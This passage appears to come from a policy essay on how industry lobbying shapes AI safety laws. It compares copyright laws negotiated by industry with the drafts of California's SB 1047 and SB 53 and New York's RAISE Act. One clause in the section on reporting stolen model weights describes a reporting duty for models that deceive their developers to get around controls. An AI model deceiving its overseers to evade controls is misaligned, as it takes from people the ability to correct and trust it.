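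Customers have a stake in release dates too. More than 11,900 of them each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months, and about 250 brought more than $10 million. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), the company reports that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5. A business that spends $10 million a year on Opus 5 would therefore pay about $1 million more if Opus 5.5 arrived 90 days later. That gives some large employers a reason to oppose a delay, even though the law would impose no duty on them.

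### Developers, suppliers, investors and customers

These businesses do not all want the same law. Frontier developers bear most of the direct duties. A chip maker that acts only as a supplier has no model release to delay, and it gets paid for its chips whether or not a particular model passes an audit. Limits on training or on new data centres would hurt its sales more than audits or release delays would.

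Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also have reason to worry about data centre rules. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) describes California legislators racing to regulate data centres while business interests try to blunt the public backlash. Google both rents computing power to Anthropic and competes with it. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. A delay that affected only Anthropic might send customers to Google's models, but it would also leave a major cloud customer with less money. Google also has its own investments to protect, and has announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

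Investors can lose money from either a delay or an accident. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that failures by AI agents could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and a loss of trust among business customers. An investor who plans to sell within months has less reason to pay to prevent such failures than one who plans to hold the shares for ten years. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research. This suggests that investors might prefer a fixed waiting period to an occasional surprise order.

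Businesses that deploy AI want cheap models, but they also want someone else to pay when a model fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish rules on how people use AI, which first burden the deploying business, from rules on models, which burden the developer. A hospital might therefore support a law that requires developers to audit their models but oppose one that requires hospitals to audit how they use them. Rules on use can also reduce developers' revenue, because customers who face more paperwork may buy less AI.

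### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent on a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO, a watchdog group, compiled the figures from official disclosures. It puts the three companies' total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

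Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) uses a wider count and puts first-quarter spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million. Much of that spending has little to do with AI safety. Even the narrower totals cover data centres, government contracts and other business as well as safety bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress.

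These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a delay. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item based on *Financial Times* reporting. If that spending made a $1.67 billion delay 0.2 percentage points less likely, it would roughly pay for itself. But the totals do not show whether a company lobbied for or against a bill, and Anthropic supported SB 53.

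Federal lobbying reports omit election spending, research grants, most public relations and all lobbying of state governments. AI developers and a few executives and investors gave more than $180 million to campaign groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is almost five times the federal lobbying spending POGO has counted since 2024 for the three companies it studied, though the two totals cover different sets of spenders.

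State spending is harder to total because each state has its own disclosure rules and records. In California, CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) found that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups spending on legislative races. This figure covers election money, not lobbying.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, and rival AI campaign groups have backed different policies. The spending shows that companies think the rules are worth influencing, but it doesn't measure how much they would pay to remove a particular safety duty.

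### When a safety law helps business

A safety law can also make a developer money. If business customers worry about dangerous failures, a credible audit could help a careful company win their contracts. A company could commission an audit voluntarily, but a legal requirement makes its rivals pay for one too and gives customers a common standard for comparison. The same argument applies, to a lesser extent, to published plans and incident reports. It is weaker when a company expects the audit to go badly, or when customers care more about price.

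Companies could also gain from a law that makes liability more predictable. If a statute treated an approved safety plan as evidence of reasonable care, a developer would pay for the plan but might face fewer successful lawsuits. Developers would then have a reason to support published plans and audits in exchange for that protection, and to resist a new liability rule that doesn't offer it. The public would gain only if the plan prevented more harm than the lost threat of lawsuits would have.

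Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states could use the same computing threshold and still disagree about which models it covers. A single definition or reporting form would save companies money without making anyone less safe, so uniform rules suit thresholds and incident reporting particularly well. But the case for uniformity gives little guidance on how strict a rule should be, and a company may campaign for one national standard because it expects that standard to be weaker than state laws.

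Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can also use safety work to avoid binding law. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described how file-sharing programmers designed software to escape copyright law. In their account, AI companies use tests and alignment research to steer officials towards voluntary standards. They quote Amodei's response to SB 1047, where he argued that the science of testing was too young for prescriptive rules. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is useless, and Amodei may have been right about the science. But a test that reassures customers can also help a company argue that an audit law is unnecessary.

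Mandatory delay is the hardest duty to present as good for business. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its competitors do not, but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. This makes commercial sense because if every developer had to wait, customers would have nowhere better to go and *f* would fall, perhaps to a few percent. Much of that protection would disappear if one strong competitor were not covered by the law.

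## Copyright laws negotiated by the industries they govern

For most of the twentieth century, Congress left the affected industries to negotiate copyright bills and then passed what they had agreed. This often gave American copyright owners a more direct way to shape the law than asking legislators to change provisions that would cost them money. Litman (1989), in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*, traces Congress's practice to a decision that a few senators made in 1905.

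### The first conferences

By 1900 American copyright law was a patchwork of amendments, and the congressional committee in charge of it struggled to gather enough members to discuss it. The Register of Copyrights, head of the federal Copyright Office, asked for an expert commission to rewrite the law. Members of the Senate Patents Committee disliked that idea. They also thought it improper for Congress to authorise a conference of interested parties, but told the Librarian of Congress they would be delighted if he called one himself.

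The Librarian invited people who already benefited from copyright, including authors, publishers, photographers, libraries and printers' unions. He asked an education association to represent the public, but it hardly took part. He did not invite the film industry or the makers of phonograph records and the paper rolls that operated player pianos. A court had held that piano rolls did not infringe a song's copyright, so roll makers did not need the composer's permission. The conferences produced a bill that would have outlawed unlicensed rolls and records.

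The roll and record makers were furious and dominated the hearings in 1906. Some accused music publishers of conspiring with one piano company to monopolize the market. Congress passed nothing, and by 1908 it had four rival bills. The chairman of the House committee promised the two sides that a text they agreed on would pass. They agreed, and a bill introduced in February 1909 became law within a month. Under the new law, once a composer had allowed one recording of a song, anyone else could make their own for 2 cents a copy.

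The manufacturers got a reasonable deal because they could block the bill, even though nobody had invited them to the conferences. Listeners, who would probably pay the 2 cents through the price of a record, could not block it. The negotiators also failed to foresee the jukebox. They let coin-operated machines play music for free because they thought songs in penny arcades would sell more sheet music, and manufacturers later built the jukebox industry on that exemption.

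Groups absent from later talks tended to lose, however powerful they were elsewhere. In 1912 film and theatre companies settled an amendment between themselves that disadvantaged authors and publishers of ordinary books. In the 1920s negotiators drafted a bill without the new radio broadcasters and at their expense, and it failed. Litman is surprised that people who remembered 1906 kept leaving groups out. She argues that the demands of absent groups got lost because every concession depended on several others.

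### The Copyright Office's abandoned proposals

In the mid-1950s Congress turned to experts and paid for a series of studies. Arthur Fisher, then the Register of Copyrights, planned to consult a panel of copyright lawyers but keep the decisions inside the Copyright Office. He died shortly before the Office finished its report. His successor, Abraham Kaminstein, published it in 1961, and industry lawyers disliked it so much that some said they would rather keep the 1909 Act.

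Kaminstein announced that the Office would drop unpopular proposals. He also brought more industries into the discussions, which eventually included over a hundred people. They spent about five years on a bill that had little in common with the 1961 report, and Congress took another eleven years to pass it.

*The 1976 Act Could Have Been Very Different* (Band, 2026) compares the early proposals with the Copyright Act that Congress passed in 1976.

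| | Copyright Office, 1961 | Copyright Act of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| When an author who has sold a copyright gets it back | Automatically after 25 years, whatever the contract says | After 35 years at the earliest, and only if the author follows a set procedure |
| Damages a court can award without proof of the owner's loss | Up to $10,000 for the whole case | Up to $10,000 for each work copied, or $50,000 if the copying was wilful |
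| Fair use, meaning limited copying without permission | A general statement of the principle and its scope | Four factors for courts to weigh, with examples such as teaching and criticism |

The maximum damages can depend heavily on whether the law counts each copied work separately. Someone who wilfully copied 100 songs would have faced at most $10,000 under the 1961 proposal, but could face $5 million under the 1976 Act. Congress has since raised the maximum to $150,000 per work, or $15 million for the same songs. Band says that the Copyright Office switched to counting each work separately after fierce lobbying by copyright lawyers, whose clients would collect the money. AI companies would pay any fines under a safety law, so they have reason to lobby for counting violations together, for example by treating a year of missed safety reports as one violation.

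Copyright owners did not win every change. The new rule on reclaiming a copyright helped publishers and record labels at the expense of authors. Band thinks some late edits to the fair use clause helped users, while another narrowed the clause.

### Congress as a mediator

*Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (Litman 1987) shows that members of Congress worked hard on the bill, but mostly at getting other people to agree. When the jukebox industry resisted paying composers, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee suggested making it fully liable for infringement if it would not negotiate. The committee sent its lawyer to Chicago to meet the industry's representatives, who eventually accepted a flat fee of $8 a year for each jukebox. The Register of Copyrights and the subcommittee members supported the deal because both sides could accept it, though none of them would have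 designed it that way.

Agreement on cable television was harder to reach. After years of failed talks, the head of the telecommunications regulator and a White House official forced a compromise on the cable, broadcasting and film companies. The cable and film companies later replaced part of it with their own deal, which Congress adopted. Educators and publishers settled on wording for fair use but still disagreed about what it meant. Congress adopted that wording too and left the courts to interpret it. In 1967, Representative Paul Jones told the House that members of the Judiciary Committee had admitted to him that they did not know what was in the bill.

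Members of Congress gave up most of their own judgement on copyright, and in return the industries drafted the laws and stopped fighting over the result. This looks more like an extreme case of the staff help that Hall and Deardorff describe than like Grossman and Helpman's model, in which the government sells a policy whose effects it understands. Litman points out that Congress never gave copyright the staff and resources it gave to tax law, which is at least as complicated.

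A reasonable defence of these negotiations is that Congress might not have replaced the badly outdated 1909 Act without them, because an organised industry could often stop a bill it disliked. But Congress did manage without such negotiations once, in 1980, when it passed rules for computer software that an expert commission had proposed.

### What a seat at the table was worth

Kaminstein thought the way to pass a bill was to give every competing interest something. The negotiators gave copyright owners broad rights that extended to uses nobody had invented yet, and gave each group of users in the talks a narrow exception written for its own needs.

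Under the 1909 Act, for example, copyright owners controlled public performances of music only if they were for profit, and in 1961 the Register of Copyrights proposed keeping that limit. Authors and composers got it removed. Schools, churches and charities then needed exceptions, and each new draft narrowed them. Educators had wanted a broad exemption for teaching, but by 1965 they were asking only for limited photocopying.

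The bill that came out of the conferences let charities hold benefit concerts without a licence only if nobody was paid, including the band. Sponsors of agricultural fairs turned up in 1967 and got an exemption without that condition, though Congress later narrowed it. Veterans' clubs had similar needs but mostly stayed out of the talks. Soon after the Act took effect, they learned that they needed a licence whenever they paid a band to play at a charity event, so they lobbied Congress for their own exemption and got it. They could do this because they already existed as organisations and owed licence fees under the law.

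Nobody represented individuals in the negotiations. Because the negotiators focused on commercial and institutional uses, they hardly discussed what people could copy at home, which became a serious question once video recorders spread. Film studios sued Sony, which made the recorders, and won in the appeals court. In 1984 the Supreme Court narrowly reversed that decision and held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use. Viewers benefited from the case partly because Sony had a large stake of its own and paid for the defence.

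If AI companies negotiated a safety law in this way, the roles in copyright would be reversed, because the law would start from a duty on developers. The narrow exceptions would go to whichever developers, cloud companies or universities had helped to write it, and companies that did not exist yet would get none. Several advocacy groups now work full time on AI safety bills, so the public would start from a better position than in 1905, when its only stand-in barely took part.

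### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

By the 1990s technology companies were strong enough to demand concessions. A 1996 treaty required its members to protect the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works, and film studios wanted a ban on breaking the locks on their new DVDs. Some courts had held the operators of online bulletin boards liable for what their users posted, even when the operators knew nothing about it. According to *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen* (Rosen, 2025), telecommunications and technology companies would not accept the ban without protection from such lawsuits, and the copyright industries agreed to provide it.

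The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 contains both halves of the deal. It bans tools for breaking digital locks, and it shields online platforms from liability for their users' infringements if the platforms did not know about the material and remove it when the copyright owner complains.

The Clinton administration had sent the question of digital fair use to a separate Conference on Fair Use, where libraries and schools had to bargain. The conference began in 1994 and never produced guidelines that both sides would broadly endorse. Five library associations also had their own lawyer in the talks over digital locks, and they had allies among electronics makers in the Digital Future Coalition.

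The exceptions from these talks were narrow. The Librarian of Congress can permit particular uses of locked works, but only for three years at a time. A library may also bypass a lock to decide whether to buy the work. The platforms, by contrast, got lasting protection for their main business.

A FindLaw review of Litman's *Digital Copyright* holds the film studios and record labels responsible for the DMCA. They got the ban they wanted on bypassing copy protection, but limiting platforms' liability for their users' infringement turned out to be a large concession. Discs have largely vanished from shops, while the limit on liability has become far more valuable to platforms because people now share whole films as easily as they once sent messages. In 2020 the Copyright Office concluded that this part of the law had become unbalanced against copyright owners. Rosen, who sympathises with the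 owners, adds that Congress had expected owners and platforms to develop standard technical tools against infringement, but no tool had qualified by 2020.

The studios had good lawyers but still misjudged which half of the bargain would matter. AI companies may do no better, because the technology their exemptions describe changes faster than film distribution did.

### The Copyright Term Extension Act

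In the same month, Congress passed a second, much simpler copyright law. The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added 20 years to both existing and future copyrights. An individual's copyright now lasts for the author's life plus 70 years instead of 50. A work made for an employer gets 95 years instead of 75.

The popular explanation is that Disney wanted to keep Mickey Mouse under copyright. *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* (Sprigman, 2002) describes Disney's representatives coming to Washington for help. Applegate notes in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* that, without a longer term, the earliest Mickey cartoons would have started to come out of copyright at the end of 2003.

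Rosen's *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (2024) describes a much broader coalition. Songwriters and their families took the lead, working through ASCAP, a society that collects royalties when its members' music is performed. Quincy Jones, Don Henley, Bob Dylan and Stephen Sondheim were among those who supported the extension in testimony or letters at hearings in 1995. Disney also lobbied, and its chief executive met the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, in early 1998. But a songwriter's family makes a more sympathetic case than a film studio does, and a sympathetic case is one of the sources of political power that Callander lists.

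Supporters also had a reasonable argument based on European law. In 1993 the European Union had moved to a term of life plus 70 years. Under the "rule of the shorter term", European countries could stop protecting a foreign work once its copyright had ended in its home country. Unless Congress matched the European term, an American songwriter's heirs could lose their European royalties 20 years before a French songwriter's heirs did. American owners stood to earn more from abroad with a longer term, but American listeners and readers would also have to pay for 20 more years.

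The opponents with the most bargaining power were restaurants and bars, which often pay royalties for the music they play. The National Restaurant Association and its allies in Congress insisted on pairing the copyright extension with a wider exemption for bars and restaurants that play broadcast music. ASCAP reached a compromise with them, and Congress passed the two measures together. The restaurants' demand had nothing to do with how long copyright should last, but they won a concession because they could hold up the bill, while critics of the longer term itself got nothing.

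On 7 October 1998 the Senate passed the final bill by unanimous consent and the House passed it by voice vote, so there is no record of how individual members voted. Carlisle (2015), in *The Shocking Truth Behind the Passage of the Sonny Bono Copyright Extension!*, takes the lack of dissent as a sign that members saw sound policy reasons for the bill. But Culpepper would also expect little dissent on an issue that few voters were following.

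Carlisle also looked at Disney's donations. Its political action committee gave to 10 of the bill's 13 initial House sponsors, but no House member got more than $5,000. The Senate sponsor, Orrin Hatch, got $6,000 and Lott got $1,000. Carlisle doubts that $1,000 could buy a majority leader. This is a fair reply to people who call the Act a bribe, but a weaker one to people who think the lobbying worked, because American farmers' donations were also tiny compared with their subsidies, and Disney's meeting with Lott may have mattered more than its donation.

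### What 20 more years were worth

Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online, challenged the Act in a case that reached the Supreme Court as *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates, filed a brief supporting him, though their politics were as different as Kenneth Arrow's and Milton Friedman's. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), examined how much the extra 20 years would encourage someone to write a book.

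A dollar that arrives many years from now is worth much less than a dollar today, because a small sum invested now would grow into a dollar by then. At an interest rate *r*, an income of $1 a year for *n* years is worth this much today:

V = (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

Suppose an author lives for 30 years after writing a book that earns $1 every year. Under the old law, she and her heirs would collect royalties for 80 years (30 plus 50). Under the new law, they would collect for 100. At 7 percent interest:

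- Years 1 to 80 are worth $14.22.
- Years 81 to 100 add $0.047.
- The increase is 0.047 ÷ 14.22, or 0.33 percent.

If the book earned $10,000 a year, the old copyright would be worth about $142,200 to its author on the day she finished writing, and the extension would add about $470. The added value depends on the interest rate, but it is small at all three rates in the brief.

| Interest rate | Gain for an individual author | Gain for a work made for an employer |
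|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28% | 1.65% |
| 7% | 0.33% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

These figures are probably too high, because few works earn a steady income for a century. When copyrights still needed renewing, owners renewed fewer than 15 percent of them, although renewal cost only a few dollars.

The extension was worth far more to the owner of an old work. If a song still earned $1 a year and was about to come out of copyright when the Act passed, its owner gained 20 years of income starting at once, which the same formula values at $10.59. That is about 224 times what the extension added to a new song with the same income. The heirs of long-dead songwriters therefore had a strong reason to lobby for a law that offered new songwriters almost nothing.

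The extension could not cause anyone to write a song in the 1920s, however much it paid those heirs. For existing works, it mostly moved money from the public to the owners. In an invented example, 10,000 people would buy an old novel at $5, the cost of printing it, but only 6,000 would at the copyright owner's price of $15. Those 6,000 readers pay the owner an extra $60,000. The other 4,000 go without a book they would have bought at cost, which benefits nobody. A film-maker who wants to adapt the novel must also find the owner and negotiate.

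Akerlof and colleagues doubted that the windfall would encourage new work indirectly. Authors might create more if they expected Congress to extend their copyrights too, but at 7 percent interest, even a copyright that never expired would be worth only 0.12 percent more than one that lasted 100 years. A studio might spend its windfall on new films, but if it can borrow, it is presumably already making every film it expects to be profitable, and extra cash would not make the others profitable.

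### Objections to the economists' brief

Liebowitz and Margolis (2004), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, accept that the extension of old copyrights produced no new works, but they think the economists' brief was otherwise careless. A tiny rise in pay could matter if many people were close to deciding to write a book. If 0.33 percent more pay led to 0.33 percent more books, a country that published 100,000 titles a year would get 330 more. Readers would have them straight away, while most of the cost of the longer copyright would come decades later. The economists could not rule this out because nobody had measured how strongly writers respond to pay.

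Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that a valuable old work may need an owner to look after it. The 2000 film *The Grinch* cost over $125 million to make. A studio might not risk that much if anyone could put the character into cigarette advertisements just before the release, and too many poor versions might spoil the character for everyone. Preventing this could be a benefit of extending existing copyrights. But studios also make expensive films from works that are out of copyright, and Liebowitz and Margolis say economists do not yet know whether the lack of copyright makes those films fewer or worse. They claim only that the case against the Act was less one-sided than the brief suggested, not that the Act was clearly worthwhile.

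The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2003. The judges had to decide whether Congress had the power to extend existing copyrights, not whether it had a good reason to.

### Why nobody sought another extension

The Act's 20-year extension began to expire at the start of 2019, and many people expected copyright owners to ask Congress for another extension before then. Lawrence Lessig, who argued Eldred's case, wrote in *Free Culture* (2004) that Congress had extended existing copyrights eleven times in forty years.

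Copyright owners never seriously tried for a twelfth extension. Carlisle points to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that 12 countries negotiated in secret, as an ideal opportunity to lengthen American copyright terms. An early leaked draft included a term of 120 years for corporate works, but a leaked text from 2015 had only 70. The copyright on the first Mickey Mouse cartoon expired in January 2024.

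In 2018, the owner of a song whose copyright was about to expire still stood to gain as much from an extension, relative to the song's income, as one in 1998. But owners could no longer argue that the United States needed to catch up with Europe, because it already had. They would have had to ask for longer protection than Europeans had, without gaining any foreign royalties from it.

Rosen thinks that unlicensed copying on large platforms had also become much more important to the copyright industries than the length of the copyright term. The Copyright Office received over 92,000 comments when it asked about the platforms' protection from lawsuits, and in 2022 senators from both parties introduced a bill to change that protection.

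A quiet vote would also have been much harder to arrange. Eldred's supporters had spread the slogan "Free the Mouse", and in 2012 a large online protest had stopped an anti-piracy bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act. Any new extension would have given the same people an obvious target. This explanation and Rosen's could both be true, since companies have limited political goodwill and will use it where they expect to gain the most. The record does not show which mattered more.

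The gains copyright owners had already made were much safer. Eldred lost his challenge to the longer copyright term, and Congress has never shortened it, although the owners have done little since to defend it. Baumgartner and colleagues also found, for lobbying in general, that existing policy is hard to change in either direction. An exemption that AI companies obtain in an early safety law could likewise outlast the reasons for granting it.

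## How AI safety bills changed in California and New York

American AI safety laws already contain narrow definitions and exemptions like those in copyright law, and successive drafts show when most of them were added. Three bills are especially well documented. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

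### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Most of SB 1047 dealt with what a developer does before anything goes wrong. The version that passed the California Legislature, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a developer to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down before training it. The developer then had to test the model, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Cloud companies had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model.

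When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The bills differ mainly in how much they require of the companies they cover.

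| Provision | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53 with committee amendments, July 2025 | SB 53 as in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages, including punitive damages | Fines only | Fines only |
| Power over releases | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk; developer must be able to shut models down | No ban; developer discloses whether it can shut a model down | No ban |
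| Reporting stolen model weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, in every case | Within 15 days, if the theft results in death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
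| Coverage | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, plus revenue above $100 million | Same computing threshold; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |

The fines are not quite comparable, because SB 1047's percentage-based fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. California's current fines are much smaller but easier to trigger, since the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a document.

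Before SB 53 was weakened, Wiener agreed in July 2025 to amendments that strengthened it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes these amendments, which drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. They added the audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The committee also cited New York as a precedent for audits, but it relied on an earlier print of the RAISE Act. New York's legislature had already passed the bill without an audit requirement.

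By September, legislators had removed the audits and much else. The committee's second analysis lists 13 changes, all made "to address opposition concerns". One took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department can now only recommend a new definition to the legislature, so any update needs another bill, giving companies another chance to block it. A second change let companies keep their risk assessments private for models they use internally. They now send the state confidential summaries.

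### The RAISE Act's three texts

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. An industry-funded campaign group later spent money to defeat him. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes a memo in which Bores called for AI companies to have a safety plan, have an outsider review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The bill the legislature voted on kept the plan and disclosure requirements but not the outside review or the protection for employees.

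The table compares three versions of the New York bill: the introduced bill (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the text that passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final text, in force from January 2027 |
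|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Liability | Fines; developers cannot shift liability to customers by contract | Fines; no private lawsuits under the act | Fines; no private lawsuits under the act |
| Power over releases | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk; attorney general can seek a court order | Same | No ban; no provision for court orders |
| Reporting stolen model weights | Within 72 hours, if there is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Same | Within 72 hours, if the theft results in death or injury |
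| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | No provision | No provision |
| Maximum fine | 5% of the cost of computing used for training, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Coverage | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |

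The first two versions also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called distillation. The final version leaves out these models and removes a general duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. Large developers must instead write and follow their own safety plans.

Some of the late changes made the law stronger. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York will also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will fund the office, and none may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New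 York’s RAISE Act*, also points out that the June text held a developer responsible for another person's misuse only if that misuse was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The final version requires only that the developer "materially" contributed to the harm.

### Reporting a theft of model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's supervision. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer discovers the theft on 2 March. On 1 November somebody uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

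Under the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, the developer would have had to report the theft to the state by 5 March if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's July draft would have set a deadline of 17 March and required no evidence of risk. Under both laws as enacted, the developer does not have to report the theft alone. The duty to report begins only after the patient's death, so officials could lose eight months in which they might have warned hospitals or looked for the thieves.

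Both laws set a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident". A theft of model weights does not count as one until somebody is hurt.

California's July draft needed changes because it covered unauthorised access to the weights of any foundation model, including many well below the frontier. An engineer who opened an old model's files without permission could have triggered a report to the attorney general. Many such reports would have wasted officials' time and might have hidden the serious ones.

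But legislators could have set a milder limit on the duty to report thefts, as they did for deception in the same definition. The July draft also made developers report any model that deceived them in order to get around their controls. In September legislators limited this duty to deception that shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe, without requiring that anyone be hurt. New York's June text already had a risk test for thefts, so trivial reports were a much smaller problem there.

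The requirement of actual harm also fits poorly with the advice SB 53 was meant to carry out. Newsom's experts supported incident reporting partly because governments learn about near misses through it in other industries, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is a near miss. New York might still get some of these reports, since its new office can consider additional reporting requirements, but a developer could object that the legislature had already decided which thefts must be reported.

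The committee's September analysis lists the harm requirement as one of 13 changes to the bill but does not show which organisations wanted each change. It names two groups that opposed the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and three business associations that would oppose it unless amended. Any of them might have asked for the harm requirement, or Wiener's staff might have offered it. New York probably copied the requirement from California's definition.

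### The cut in New York's fines

New York's maximum fines fell twice. The June text replaced percentages of a developer's computing spending with flat amounts of $10 million and $30 million, which equal the original percentages for a developer that had spent $200 million. For a developer that had spent $2 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million in the June text, and then to $1 million in the final law.

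The final act sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, repeats those figures as existing law. If a developer failed to report five incidents and a court counted each failure separately, its maximum total penalty would be $13 million, compared with $130 million under the June text.

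The cut in the maximum penalty for a repeat violation, from $30 million to $3 million, matters more to smaller developers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fell from 6 percent of revenue to 0.6 percent. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $30 million in about four hours and $3 million in about 23 minutes, so neither amount would deter it much.

The loss of court orders may have weakened enforcement more, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense but cannot pay to avoid obeying a court order. Under the June text, the attorney general could have asked a judge to make a company publish its safety plan or stop releasing a dangerous model.

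Consistency with California is a better explanation for the cut than vague drafting, which cannot explain it because the $10 million figure was already clear. But consistency does not explain why New York's maximum is higher for repeat violations, since California's is $1 million even for those. The higher figure looks like a compromise between Hochul and Bores. MultiState does not report which of them proposed it, or whether any company asked for lower fines.

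### Late amendments and private negotiations

In both states, important changes came late. Legislators amended SB 1047 at least nine times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the last two amended versions to 19 and 22 August, before the final votes on 28 and 29 August. The last amendments to SB 53 came on 5 September 2025. When the Assembly committee considered them six days later, its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The committee's list of supporters and opponents may therefore reflect their views on an earlier version of the bill.

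Late changes are not necessarily improper. Legislators often settle the hardest disputes only when a deadline forces them to, and a public hearing on every draft would give a well-funded opponent more chances to delay. But an advocacy group with a small staff may struggle to study a new definition in six days, and a company with a large legal team has an advantage.

New York goes further by letting a governor change a bill after the legislature has passed it. A governor who dislikes part of a bill can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsor and legislative leaders. She signs the original bill, and the leaders introduce a second one containing the agreed changes. For the RAISE Act, the process took nine months:

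- June 2025: both chambers pass the bill.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs it after negotiating changes with Bores.
- 6 January 2026: legislators introduce the amending bill.
- 11 March 2026: the second chamber passes it.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs it, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The amending bill repealed everything the first bill had added on AI and replaced it with new text. It also moved the starting date from March 2026, 90 days after the first bill was signed, to January 2027.

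Hochul had great bargaining power because Bores could not keep the June text by refusing to negotiate. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto it or replace it entirely with California's law, SB 53. If Bores believed her, any terms he preferred to SB 53 were a gain, and he kept the 72-hour deadline. SB 53 also gave Hochul a ready-made alternative, so concessions that California's legislators had made to their own opponents passed into New York law.

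This procedure also helps anyone who wants a bill weakened. Opponents who have lost a vote in both chambers can spend six months lobbying the governor, and they only need to persuade her that the bill goes too far. Copyright negotiators drafted bills for Congress, but nothing published about the RAISE Act shows that companies took part in the negotiations. They may have lobbied Hochul's staff, or she may have wanted a single national standard for her own reasons.

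### Were the changes removals or repairs?

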